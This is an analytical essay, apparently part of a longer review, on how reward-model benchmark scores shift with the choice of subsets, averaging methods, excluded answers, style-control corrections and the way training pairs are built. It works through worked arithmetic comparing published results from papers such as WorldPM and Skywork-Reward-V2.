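A JudgeBench score also depends on which pairs a study uses. The official results come from the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 270, which consist of 154 knowledge, 51 reasoning, 34 math and 31 coding pairs. Knowledge pairs make up 57% of the Claude set, compared with 44% of the GPT-4o set.

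This difference alone can change a score. If o3-mini (high) had the same accuracy in each category on Claude's pairs as on GPT-4o's, its micro-average would fall from 80.9% to 78.0%. The 40M model's would fall only from 81.7% to 81.5%, because its accuracy varies less between categories.

The effect is much larger for the two models that wrote the pairs. Claude leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on the 350 pairs. Combining the published scores for both parts gives about 55.8% for Claude and 55.4% for GPT-4o on all 620 pairs, which reduces the lead to about 0.4 points. Neither comparison is neutral, because the 350 pairs disadvantage GPT-4o and the combined set disadvantages both models.

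It is also unclear how the published scores on Claude's pairs were averaged and which pairs they cover. GPT-4o's 53.9% can't be a micro-average over all 270 pairs, because 145 correct verdicts would give 53.7% and 146 would give 54.1%. It could be a macro-average, or it could cover only the 154 knowledge pairs, since 83 of 154 is 53.9%. Claude's 44.8% fits either 121 of 270 or 69 of 154. If both scores cover only knowledge pairs, GPT-4o did better on Claude's knowledge pairs than on its own, where it got 50.6%, which would leave little reason to think that Claude's pairs are harder in general.

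When a study doesn't say which part of a benchmark it used, the category scores can help identify it. The 40M model's coding score of 85.7% is 36 of 42, but no number of correct verdicts out of the combined 73 coding pairs gives that percentage, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues must have used the 350 pairs.

*Diffusion Reward Models* describes both parts of JudgeBench but takes most of its baseline scores from an earlier paper. These scores match those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on most benchmarks, so the JudgeBench baselines probably cover only the first part, which has 350 pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports testing the remaining baseline models "under the same protocol", which suggests that they were also tested on only those 350 pairs. Researchers who tested their own model on all 620 pairs and copied these baselines would be comparing scores from different tests.

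### What happens without Ties

Leaving out a whole domain has a predictable effect. If a model's average over six domains is *m* and it scores *t* on the missing one, its new average is

$$\frac{6m-t}{5} = m + \frac{m-t}{5}$$

The average therefore rises for models that do worse on the missing domain than on the others, and falls for models that do better. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties, the domain whose questions have several correct answers. Applying the same change to the scores that Malik and colleagues publish gives:

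| Reward model | Ties | Official average | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 90.1 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 |

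Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B moves from sixth place to third, going from 2.1 points behind LMUnit-llama3.1-70b to almost a point ahead. Among the 21 top models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B moves from 13th to seventh, while a 70-billion-parameter model by Malik and colleagues drops from 11th to 16th.

Leaving Ties out of the average especially helps the smallest Skywork models. The version with 0.6 billion parameters scores only 34.0 on Ties, so its average rises from 61.3 to 66.7 without it. It then trails the 8B version in the same series by 12.5 points instead of 16.9. Someone deciding whether a small reward model is good enough could reach a different conclusion depending on whether the average includes Ties.

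*Beyond Rubrics* has a good reason to leave out the Ties domain, since its judges only pick a best response, but its averages can't be compared with the official ones. Its best result is 86.8%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Eval-Skill, the paper's method of giving a judge written guidance for each domain. That is slightly above the official 86.5% average of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, which includes Ties, but below the 87.1% that the Skywork model scores without Ties. Even the comparison without Ties isn't exact, because *Beyond Rubrics* tests on fewer items.

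#### Reserving items for development

The study reserves 100 random items from each of the five remaining domains to develop the guidance. This is good practice, because testing on the same items would reward guidance that fits their peculiarities. But taking the same number from every domain affects the small ones most:

| Domain | All items | Items left for the test | Points per test item |
|---|---|---|---|
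| Focus | 495 | 395 | 0.05 |
| Factuality | 475 | 375 | 0.05 |
| Safety | 450 | 350 | 0.06 |
| Math | 183 | 83 | 0.24 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 60 | 0.33 |

A Precise Instruction Following item now counts more than six times as much as a Focus item, compared with about three times in the full benchmark. Cutting the Precise Instruction Following domain from 160 items to 60 also raises its standard error from 4.0 to 6.5 points for a judge with 50% accuracy. The study averages three runs, which reduces random variation in the judge's answers but doesn't make up for the missing items. Reserving a fixed share of each domain, such as 20%, would have kept the original proportions.

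Random selection shouldn't favor any particular model, and comparisons within the study are fairly reliable. The judge Qwen3-8B averages 57.0% without Eval-Skill and 70.5% with it. Micro-averaging over the same test items would give 63.3% and 76.9%. The choice of average changes both scores by about six points, but the improvement is 13.4 points with one average and 13.5 with the other.

RM-Bench's chat domain is too small for this approach. *Beyond Rubrics* reserves 50 of the domain's 129 prompts and tests on the other 79. If it reserves 100 of the 529 math prompts and gives the domains equal weight, each chat test prompt counts 5.4 times as much as a math test prompt.

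### Removing one model's answers from MBPP-Plus

WorldPM left out Claude 3 Haiku's answers from PPE's programming test, MBPP-Plus, because of a possible bias. The test uses answers from four models. For Haiku, the correlation between an answer's length and its correctness was −0.62, so its longer answers were more often wrong than its shorter ones. For the other three models, the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.05.

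A reward model could use this pattern without understanding any code. Suppose that half the answers are correct, and that the lengths of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. Always choosing the shorter answer would then give these results:

| Correlation between length and correctness | Accuracy from choosing the shorter answer |
|---|---|
| −0.62 (Haiku) | 87% |
| −0.13 | 57% |
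| +0.05 | 47% |

PPE aims to sample about a quarter of the prompts from each model. Under these assumptions, including Haiku would raise the rule's accuracy on MBPP-Plus by roughly nine points. MBPP-Plus is one of five correctness tests, so the rule's PPE correctness score would rise by almost two points. A reward model that always preferred longer answers would lose about as much.

This bias matters more for WorldPM than for most studies because its models lost their preference for long answers as training went on. If the test had included Haiku's answers, that change alone could have lowered the loss on MBPP-Plus and made the models look better at judging code. Removing those answers makes the trend easier to interpret.

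There are also reasons to keep them. Haiku's long, faulty programs are natural errors, and a reward model may have to score similar ones when it is used to train a language model. Length may also carry real information, for example if Haiku writes more when it struggles with a task. Researchers who remove answers because of a correlation in the test data also need a rule for how strong the correlation must be. Without one, readers can't tell whether the researchers would have removed a group of answers that made their own model look worse.

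Excluding Haiku also means that the MBPP-Plus score and the correctness average can't be compared with published PPE scores, which include it. PPE's evidence that its scores predict RLHF results comes from the full test, so it may not apply to the reduced one.

The exclusion seems right for studying how reward models change during training, since the experiment evaluates every model on the same reduced test. It would be a mistake in a table that also lists other studies' PPE scores. Reporting scores with and without the exclusion would serve both purposes and take almost no extra work, because the reward model only has to score the answers once.

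### One reward model in two papers

ArmoRM appears in both WorldPM and *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which makes it possible to see how much such choices can add up to:

| Benchmark | WorldPM | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | 60.2 | 60.6 | −0.4 |
| PPE correctness | 64.3 | 60.6 | +3.7 |
| RMB | 72.3 | 64.6 | +7.7 |
| RewardBench | 89.8 | 90.4 | −0.6 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 69.2 | +6.2 |

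The two papers' results differ most on RMB and RM-Bench, the two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues changed most. They use only RMB's pairs, which are easier than its lists, and only one of RM-Bench's styles. A reader who didn't know this might think the two papers had tested different versions of ArmoRM.

The missing Haiku answers probably don't explain the whole difference on PPE correctness. Excluding them would have to raise the MBPP-Plus score by 18.5 points to raise the average of the five tests by 3.7. If Haiku wrote a quarter of the answers, ArmoRM would have to be 74 points less accurate on them than on the rest, which would be extreme even for a model that always chose the longer answer. Some other difference between the two tests must account for much of the gap.

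#### Averages over several benchmarks

Many papers also average scores across benchmarks, and there is no official rule for doing so. Liu, Zeng and colleagues take the plain mean of seven scores, including two from PPE and one from each version of RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* leaves out the original RewardBench and averages the other six.

InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 87.6 on RewardBench, far above its other results. Its average is therefore higher in the first paper, which averages seven benchmarks including RewardBench, than in the second, which averages six without it (65.2 against 61.6). It is a point ahead of Starling-RM-34B in the first average but 0.3 points behind in the second. Leaving out RewardBench removes almost all of the lead. The rest of the change comes from PPE correctness, where Starling-RM-34B scores 57.5 in the first paper and 60.3 in the second.

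Column headings can also hide differences in which items were scored. *Diffusion Reward Models* labels its RMB column "RMB Pairwise", but the baselines it shares with *Skywork-Reward-V2* have the same values as that paper's general RMB column. GPT-4o's 73.8% in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* column can't be its average on pairs. It scored 81.5% on the helpfulness pairs, so that average would require about 66% on the harmlessness pairs. This is less than the 68.2% it scored on the harmlessness lists, where it has to get every comparison right. At least some scores in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* column therefore include lists. If *Diffusion Reward Models* tested its own models only on pairs, they have an advantage over those baselines.

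## Controlling for style

A reward model that gives higher scores to long, well-formatted answers will do well on a benchmark where the better answers are usually longer, and badly on one where the worse answers are usually longer. "Style control" refers to several procedures that try to separate this effect from how the model scores content. RM-Bench rewrites the responses, Chatbot Arena adds style to the regression that ranks language models, and WorldPM adds a style term to the reward model's own scores. Style-controlled scores from different procedures can't be compared with each other.

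### RM-Bench's nine comparisons

The original responses in RM-Bench are mostly detailed answers by GPT-4o with Markdown formatting, such as headers, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to produce a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to produce a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, which gives nine comparisons between a chosen response and a rejected one.

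Here is a filled matrix for one prompt, with invented scores in brackets:

| | Concise rejected (1.6) | Detailed rejected (1.9) | Formatted rejected (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise chosen (2.0)** | Right (Normal) | Right (Hard) | Wrong (Hard) |
| **Detailed chosen (3.1)** | Right (Easy) | Right (Normal) | Wrong (Hard) |
| **Formatted chosen (3.3)** | Right (Easy) | Right (Easy) | Wrong (Normal) |

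Normal accuracy is computed from the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. Easy accuracy uses the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more attractive style, and Hard accuracy uses the three cells above it, where the rejected response has the more attractive style. This model gets 3 of 3 Easy comparisons right, 2 of 3 Normal and 1 of 3 Hard. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a real reward model, scores 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard in the chat domain.

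The average over all nine cells hides this pattern. A model that always preferred the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles were equal, would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as a model that always guessed. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B have almost the same average (70.1% and 70.0%), but their Hard scores are 46.6% and 53.0%.

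A model that prefers short, plain answers also gets a high Hard score, so such a score doesn't always mean that a model is unaffected by style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scores 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy. The Easy score minus the Hard score is more informative than either score alone. It is 42 points for the Skywork model, −12 for SOLAR, and would be about zero for a model unaffected by style.

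Even this difference depends partly on how well the model judges content. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any formatted answer. If it scores correct content only 0.3 above incorrect content, it ranks a formatted incorrect answer above an unformatted correct one. If the margin for content is 0.8, it ranks the correct answer higher, although its preference for formatting is just as strong.

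That probably explains much of the variation between domains. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy is 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, but 93.4% in safety, where a refusal differs greatly from harmful instructions. The overall 46.6% is the mean of these four scores. Without safety it would be 31.0%, so describing the model as slightly worse than guessing understates how poorly it does in chat, math and code.

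#### How different the styles are

The size of the style difference also varies, as the average lengths in tokens show:

| Domain | Concise chosen | Formatted chosen | Formatted rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 423 | 489 |
| Safety | 25 | 385 | 438 |
| Math | 319 | 720 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 664 | 658 |

The concise version of a correct answer is about a tenth as long as the formatted version in chat, but three quarters as long in code. A Hard comparison is therefore a much stronger test of length preference in chat than in code.

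The table also shows that length affects Normal accuracy. In chat, formatted rejected answers are on average 16% longer than formatted chosen ones, which gives a small advantage to models that score short answers higher. SOLAR has the highest Normal accuracy in chat (82.7%) of the models Liu and colleagues tested, but ranks only 14th overall.

#### Does Hard accuracy matter for training?

Liu and colleagues also looked at style in their training experiment with four reward models. Language models trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy in chat depended less on style in Arena-Hard. This trend comes mostly from one reward model, trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which has a Hard score of 53%. The other three score between 13% and 20%.

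### Regression in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena doesn't rewrite anything. It ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each model has a strength θ and the difference between two strengths gives the probability that users prefer one model's response. Style control adds a term to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta^{T} Z)}}$$

*Z* contains the differences in style between the two responses, and β measures how much voters reward each difference. The regression estimates β and the models' strengths together from the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone.

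Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a difference of 0.41 in the exponent. If A's responses are longer and the regression attributes 0.24 of this to length, a strength difference of about 0.17 remains. A would then be expected to win about 54% of votes if the responses were equally long. β has to be estimated from many pairs with different lengths, because votes between A and B can't separate the effect of strength from that of length if A's responses are always longer by the same proportion.

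Arena-Hard applies a similar correction to the verdicts of its AI judge. AlpacaEval corrects only for length. It fits a regression to its judge's preferences and estimates the win rate a language model would have if its responses were as long as the baseline model's. All these corrections produce scores for language models, so a reward model benchmark would have to adapt them.

### WorldPM's correction

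Wang and colleagues adapted the Arena method to reward models. For each test pair they calculate

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{T} Z$$

where *D* is the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other. *Z* covers four features: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, the difference between the responses is divided by their sum, so 100 tokens against 300 gives (100 − 300)/(100 + 300) = −0.5. Wang and colleagues then normalize these values, a step the examples below leave out.

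They choose α and β to give the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the labels of the test set. The sign of *R* then replaces the sign of *D* as the verdict. With α = 1, a single style feature (length) and β = 0.8, the correction works like this:

| Chosen response | *D* | *Z* | *R* | Verdict without control | Verdict with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, small margin | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | Right | Wrong |
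| Longer, small margin against it | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 | Wrong | Right |
| Shorter, large margin | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | Right | Right |

In the first row, a correct verdict becomes wrong because the chosen response is shorter and β favors longer ones. The regression would produce a positive β only if the second case were common enough to outweigh the first. A positive β therefore means that the labels favor long responses more than the reward model does. If the reward model favors them more than the labels do, β is negative and the correction penalizes long responses.

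Chatbot Arena estimates the effect of style and leaves it out of the ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues add it to the verdict. They reason that if every reward model gets the style adjustment that suits it best, differences in style preference can no longer explain why one model beats another.

#### Why controlled and plain accuracy aren't comparable

The adjustment uses information from the test labels that the reward model doesn't have. For example, a reward model that gives random scores has a plain accuracy of 50%. On a test set where the shorter response is right 75% of the time, the regression would give those scores almost no weight (α close to zero) and penalize length, which would raise the controlled accuracy to about 75% with no contribution from the reward model.

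A controlled score therefore measures the reward model and the correction together. It can be used to compare models that received the same correction on the same pairs, but it shouldn't appear next to uncorrected accuracies from other papers. A developer couldn't get the same accuracy by using the reward model alone.

Fitting the coefficients on one half of the test set and measuring accuracy on the other would remove any overfitting. Overfitting should be small anyway with only a few coefficients, at least on PPE's 16,038 human votes. The random model would still get about 75%, because both halves would have the same link between length and correctness. Reporting the accuracy from the style features alone would be more useful, because it would show how much the reward model adds.

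Controlling for style can't raise the loss on the fitted pairs, because setting β to zero gives the uncontrolled loss. It can lower accuracy, though, because the regression doesn't optimize accuracy directly. For example, one 7B model's accuracy on RMB's harmlessness pairs drops from 66.8% to 62.9% with control.

### How much control changes WorldPM's results

Wang and colleagues publish accuracies both with and without control for one set of experiments. They fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model or from WorldPM, which had already trained on the StackExchange pairs. The effect of control is especially large on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the rejected response contains an inserted factual error:

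| 7B model fine-tuned on | Plain accuracy, without and with WorldPM | Gain | Controlled accuracy, without and with WorldPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 51.9, 65.1 | 13.2 | 78.3, 82.2 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 57.4, 66.7 | 9.3 | 80.2, 81.0 | 0.8 |
| RLHFlow | 57.0, 66.7 | 9.7 | 82.2, 82.6 | 0.4 |

By plain accuracy, starting from WorldPM makes a model much better at detecting factual errors. Controlling for style removes most of this gain, and for RLHFlow the remainder is half a pair out of 129. The likely reason is that WorldPM training weakens the preference for long answers, which raises plain accuracy on a set where the wrong answers are longer.

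The larger model's advantage shrinks in the same way. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 without WorldPM, the 72B model beats the 7B model on these pairs by 25.6 points in plain accuracy (77.5% against 51.9%), but by only 2.7 points with style control (81.0% against 78.3%). Part of this narrowing could come from the correction itself, which raises weak models' scores most if length alone predicts many of the labels.

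The chat pairs are an extreme case. Both sets of tables compare starting from WorldPM with starting without it across 18 test sets, three datasets and two model sizes, which gives 108 comparisons. Controlling for style reverses the direction of the effect in only seven of them, and the gains and losses in those seven are all below two points. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that the controlled and uncontrolled results broadly agree on where WorldPM helps, although they can differ greatly on how much it helps.

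#### Who labeled the pairs

Controlling for style also has different effects on the three subjective test sets, whose losses didn't fall with more training. It makes almost no difference on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled. It substantially lowers the loss on PPE's votes from Chatbot Arena and RMB's labels from GPT-4, and the reduction grows as the models get larger and are trained on more data.

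Wang and colleagues conclude that subjective test sets are very sensitive to style unless they are carefully annotated. This is plausible, but the size of the effect measures the mismatch between the reward model's style preferences and those in the labels. If the annotators and the reward model favored long answers equally, correcting for style would change nothing. A small effect is good evidence that the annotators were neutral only if it stays small when the reward model's preferences change, as it does for HelpSteer2.

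A conflict over length probably doesn't explain why the loss on HelpSteer2's helpfulness labels stayed flat, because controlling for length revealed no improvement. On Arena votes, the control puts the 72B model ahead of the 7B one, but on GPT-4's labels the 72B model remains slightly behind. More training data still brings no steady improvement on any of the three sets, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

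They also tested the features separately. Controlling for length has more effect than controlling for Markdown, and controlling for both has the most.

#### How the preference for length fades

Wang and colleagues track the models' use of style during training with the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here, the variables are whether the model prefers the first response and whether the first response is longer. If the longer response and the model's preferred response each come first half the time, phi is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer response. A model that picks it 70% of the time has a phi of 0.4. If the labels favor the longer response 60% of the time, their phi is 0.2, and the model relies on length more than it should.

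They found this pattern on held-out StackExchange pairs, where the labels favor longer answers but the models' predictions correlate with length more strongly than the labels do. The gap tends to shrink with more data and larger models.

Early in training, the models got 82% of pairs right when the chosen answer was the longer one, and 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose steadily on the second. So the models seem to have first learned a rough rule, to prefer the longer answer, and later learned its exceptions.

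Wang and colleagues checked the trends on all their test sets with style control and report that the main trends remain. On the adversarial and objective sets where style control matters, its effect stays constant or shrinks with training, as expected if the models themselves are overcoming a bias towards length.

#### When AlpacaEval and its length-controlled version disagree

The fine-tuned reward models also picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. For the models fine-tuned on RLHFlow, the results were:

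| Reward model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard | Arena Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B without WorldPM | 53.2 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| 7B with WorldPM | 51.0 | 46.3 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| 72B without WorldPM | 65.5 | 57.0 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| 72B with WorldPM | 66.3 | 55.6 | 90.8 | 91.8 |

Starting from WorldPM lowers the 7B model's ordinary AlpacaEval score by 2.3 points but leaves its length-controlled score almost unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the model picks shorter responses of about the same quality, and AlpacaEval's judge favors longer ones. The 72B model's ordinary score instead rises by 0.8 points, while its length-controlled score falls by 1.4.

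AlpacaEval's raw and length-controlled scores lead to different conclusions about WorldPM at each size. Arena Hard doesn't have this problem here, perhaps because its judge gives concise answers higher scores. In the earlier test with 256 responses per prompt, AlpacaEval clearly separated the 72B model from the 7B model only after length control, while Arena Hard showed the difference either way.

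### Why ArmoRM has two RM-Bench scores

Wang and colleagues test only RM-Bench's original responses because they have their own correction. These responses fill one of the matrix's nine cells, in which both answers are detailed and formatted, so the test leaves out every Easy and Hard comparison. Their regression can adjust for the remaining differences in length, but it can't show how a model chooses between a concise correct answer and a formatted wrong one.

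ArmoRM scores 75.4 in WorldPM and 69.2 in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Part of this 6.2-point gap arises because WorldPM tests only matching styles, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses the full matrix and averages accuracy on Easy (80.4), Normal (71.5) and Hard (55.8). Normal accuracy, which covers only matching styles, is 2.3 points above that average, leaving 3.9 points unexplained.

Style control probably doesn't explain the 75.4, although Wang and colleagues don't say whether they applied it to that score. In their fine-tuning experiments, control raised the average scores of the 7B models trained without WorldPM by six to seven points on RM-Bench and five to eight on RewardBench. ArmoRM's RewardBench score in the same table is 89.8, slightly below the 90.4 that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report without control. A controlled score would probably be well above 90.4.

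The averaging is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues average over "subsets", and their later tables split RM-Bench into five, with separate scores for safety prompts that a model should answer and those it should refuse. If they averaged those five, safety would count for 40% of the score instead of the official 25%. With *A* as the average over four domains and *S* as the safety score, the new average is

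$$\frac{4A + S}{5} = A + \frac{S - A}{5}$$

For ArmoRM to go from 71.5 to 75.4, its Normal accuracy on safety would have to be about 91%. That is an ordinary score for a reward model of its generation, as the detailed results from Liu and colleagues show:

| Reward model | Normal accuracy on safety | Normal, four domains | Normal, five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.1 | 74.7 | 79.0 |
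| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 93.7 | 71.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 90.2 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 88.7 | 70.7 | 74.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 91.0 (needed) | 71.5 | 75.4 |

So the averaging could account for all of the remaining difference. The choice of cell may also matter, since Normal accuracy covers three cells and Wang and colleagues use one, but the published scores don't separate the three. Rescoring ArmoRM and saving all nine cells for each subset would settle the question.

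The score is still useful within WorldPM. Wang and colleagues compare ArmoRM's 75.4 with 72.5 for a model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs, and both numbers come from the same procedure.

### Is style part of quality?

One objection to all these corrections is that length and formatting can make an answer better. A longer answer may cover more of the question, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Wang and colleagues find a weak positive correlation between length and votes on StackExchange, which they consider natural because a longer reply often reflects more effort.

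The objection has some force against RM-Bench's chat domain, where a Hard comparison may pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a wrong one of more than 400. The wrong answer may also contain a lot of accurate information that the concise one leaves out, and a user who wanted an explanation could reasonably prefer it if the error was minor. The objection is much weaker in math and code, because formatting can't make up for a wrong solution.

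The best reason to measure how strongly a reward model relies on length is that this reliance can cause problems in training. Even if longer answers in the test data are usually better, a language model in RLHF can learn to write longer answers without making them better, and a reward model that uses length as a sign of quality will reward the padding.

A regression can't separate useful length from padding. If longer answers win because they are more complete, controlling for length removes some of the credit they get for completeness. Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking estimates which language model would win if the responses had the same style. That helps someone studying the models' abilities, but a company whose users will read the responses as written also needs the ordinary ranking.

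WorldPM's correction partly avoids the objection because it gives each reward model whatever style preference the labels support, rather than assuming that style is irrelevant. However, the corrected score no longer shows whether the reward model had a harmful style preference of its own. Plain accuracy or RM-Bench's matrix is better for that. Wang and colleagues publish scores both with and without control, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

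#### Reward models that separate style themselves

Another approach is to use a multi-objective reward model, which can score correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on RM-Bench's concise and detailed responses. If the separation worked, detailed responses would get higher verbosity scores whether or not they were correct, and chosen responses would get higher correctness scores regardless of length.

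The correctness scores clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in safety. In math and code, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. A separate output for verbosity therefore doesn't guarantee that the correctness score measures correctness, particularly where mistakes are subtle.

#### Styles that no one controlled for

RM-Bench and WorldPM cover only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, a preference their matrix doesn't measure. They also suggest that reward models may favor particular phrases, such as "think step by step". Wang and colleagues mention emotional tone and cultural preferences. A "style-controlled" score can still reflect any of these.

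When researchers can write or select new test responses, matching them on style is a simple alternative to regression. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* measures whether reward models prefer a stereotypical sentence that fits the context to an unrelated one. The unrelated sentences averaged 6.6 words and the stereotypical ones 8.4, so length could have explained the results. Controlling for length with regression left the results essentially unchanged. When the study repeated the test with unrelated sentences of matching length, all five models kept the same direction of preference. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

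### Hard accuracy since 2024

Liu and colleagues presented the 46.6% Hard score as evidence that even state-of-the-art reward models did worse than guessing when style worked against them. It belonged to the model with the best average, not the best Hard score. Nemotron-340B-Reward, for example, had 56.1%. Newer models do far better, as the scores from Liu, Zeng and colleagues show:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
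|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The rise from 46.6% to 93.5% is almost four times the 12-point gap between InternLM2-20B-Reward's two published Hard scores, so differences in procedure are unlikely to explain it. The claim that leading reward models can't beat guessing on Hard comparisons is out of date.

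Larger models in the series have smaller gaps between Easy and Hard accuracy. From the 0.6B to the 8B Qwen3 model, Easy accuracy rises by 1.6 points and Hard accuracy by 15.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues take the smaller gaps as a sign that their training data leads to less biased models.

The gap alone can't confirm this, because Normal accuracy rose too. A model that has become better at recognizing errors will get more Hard comparisons right even if formatting raises its scores as much as before. RM-Bench already has every model score the same answer in three styles, and those scores can be used to check. If the formatted version of a correct answer still scores well above the concise one, formatting still raises the model's scores, but correctness now counts for more. Such a model could still reward padding when a language model in training writes several correct answers of different lengths.

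## How changes to the training pairs affect scores

Two reward models trained on the same dataset may have learned from different preference pairs. UltraFeedback, for example, has four rated responses to each prompt, and a developer has to turn them into pairs before training. Suppose that the ratings for one prompt are 9, 8, 6 and 3:

| Method | Training pairs | Average gap in rating |
|---|---|---|
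| Every combination | 9–8, 9–6, 9–3, 8–6, 8–3, 6–3 | 3.3 |
| Two pairs with no response in common | For example, 9–8 and 6–3 | 2.0 |
| Highest against lowest | 9–3 | 6.0 |

Pairing every combination of responses, instead of only the highest-scored with the lowest-scored, adds pairs with similar scores, such as 9 and 8, to the reward model's training data.

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues took two pairs from each prompt, with no response appearing in both, which gave them about 100,000 pairs. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained mostly on Magpie, a group of datasets written by language models. Each Magpie prompt has five responses, and the pair is the two that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest.

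### Ratings, comparisons and votes

HelpSteer2 has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If one response is more helpful and the other more correct, the developer's choice of rating determines which one is labelled as preferred. Wang and colleagues used helpfulness, as did Liu and colleagues, who kept only the 7,221 pairs, out of roughly 10,000, whose helpfulness ratings differed. WorldPM's version also has about 7,000 pairs, so the two studies probably used nearly the same data.

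HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons to responses that already had ratings. Researchers can therefore compare training methods by training one reward model to predict the ratings and another on the comparisons, with the same prompts and responses for both. If the two models used unrelated datasets, a difference in their scores could come from the method or from the data.

With votes, a developer has to decide how large a difference to require. Wang and colleagues tested this on StackExchange by training a model on each of four groups:

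| Difference in votes | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| 3–5 | 84.2 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| 6–10 | 85.5 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| 11 or more | 85.2 | 74.2 | 71.1 |

The paper concludes that the difference in votes doesn't affect performance, but its table doesn't support this very well. Scores on RewardBench are more than five points higher with the larger differences, while scores on RM-Bench are about four points higher with the smallest. Some of this could be chance, but a developer who used only one of the two benchmarks would choose opposite rules depending on which one it was.

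Filtering can change a dataset more than pairing does. WildGuardMix is a safety dataset with about 87,000 training examples, and Liu and colleagues used 6,709 pairs from it. They dropped the ordinary prompts because an early version of their reward model already handled them well. Adding all the adversarial prompts made the model worse at general preferences, so they kept only those that the early version had judged correctly. Someone who trained on the unfiltered WildGuardMix would have a very different set, and couldn't reproduce this one without the early version of the reward model.

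### How large the effect is

In the simplest controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, it scored 69.0 with Quora, 77.0 with Reddit and 84.4 with StackExchange. On RMB, it scored higher with Quora (66.1) than with Reddit (59.5), so the order of the datasets depends on the benchmark.

Their fine-tuning experiment with three preference datasets shows the effect too. These are the scores of the models that started without WorldPM:

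| Model and test set | Style control | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RMB harmlessness | Yes | 72.7 | 69.7 | 62.9 |
| 7B, RMB harmlessness | No | 68.4 | 69.2 | 66.8 |
| 7B, RM-Bench math | Yes | 70.7 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 7B, RM-Bench math | No | 69.1 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| 72B, RMB harmlessness | Yes | 69.4 | 69.6 | 60.5 |
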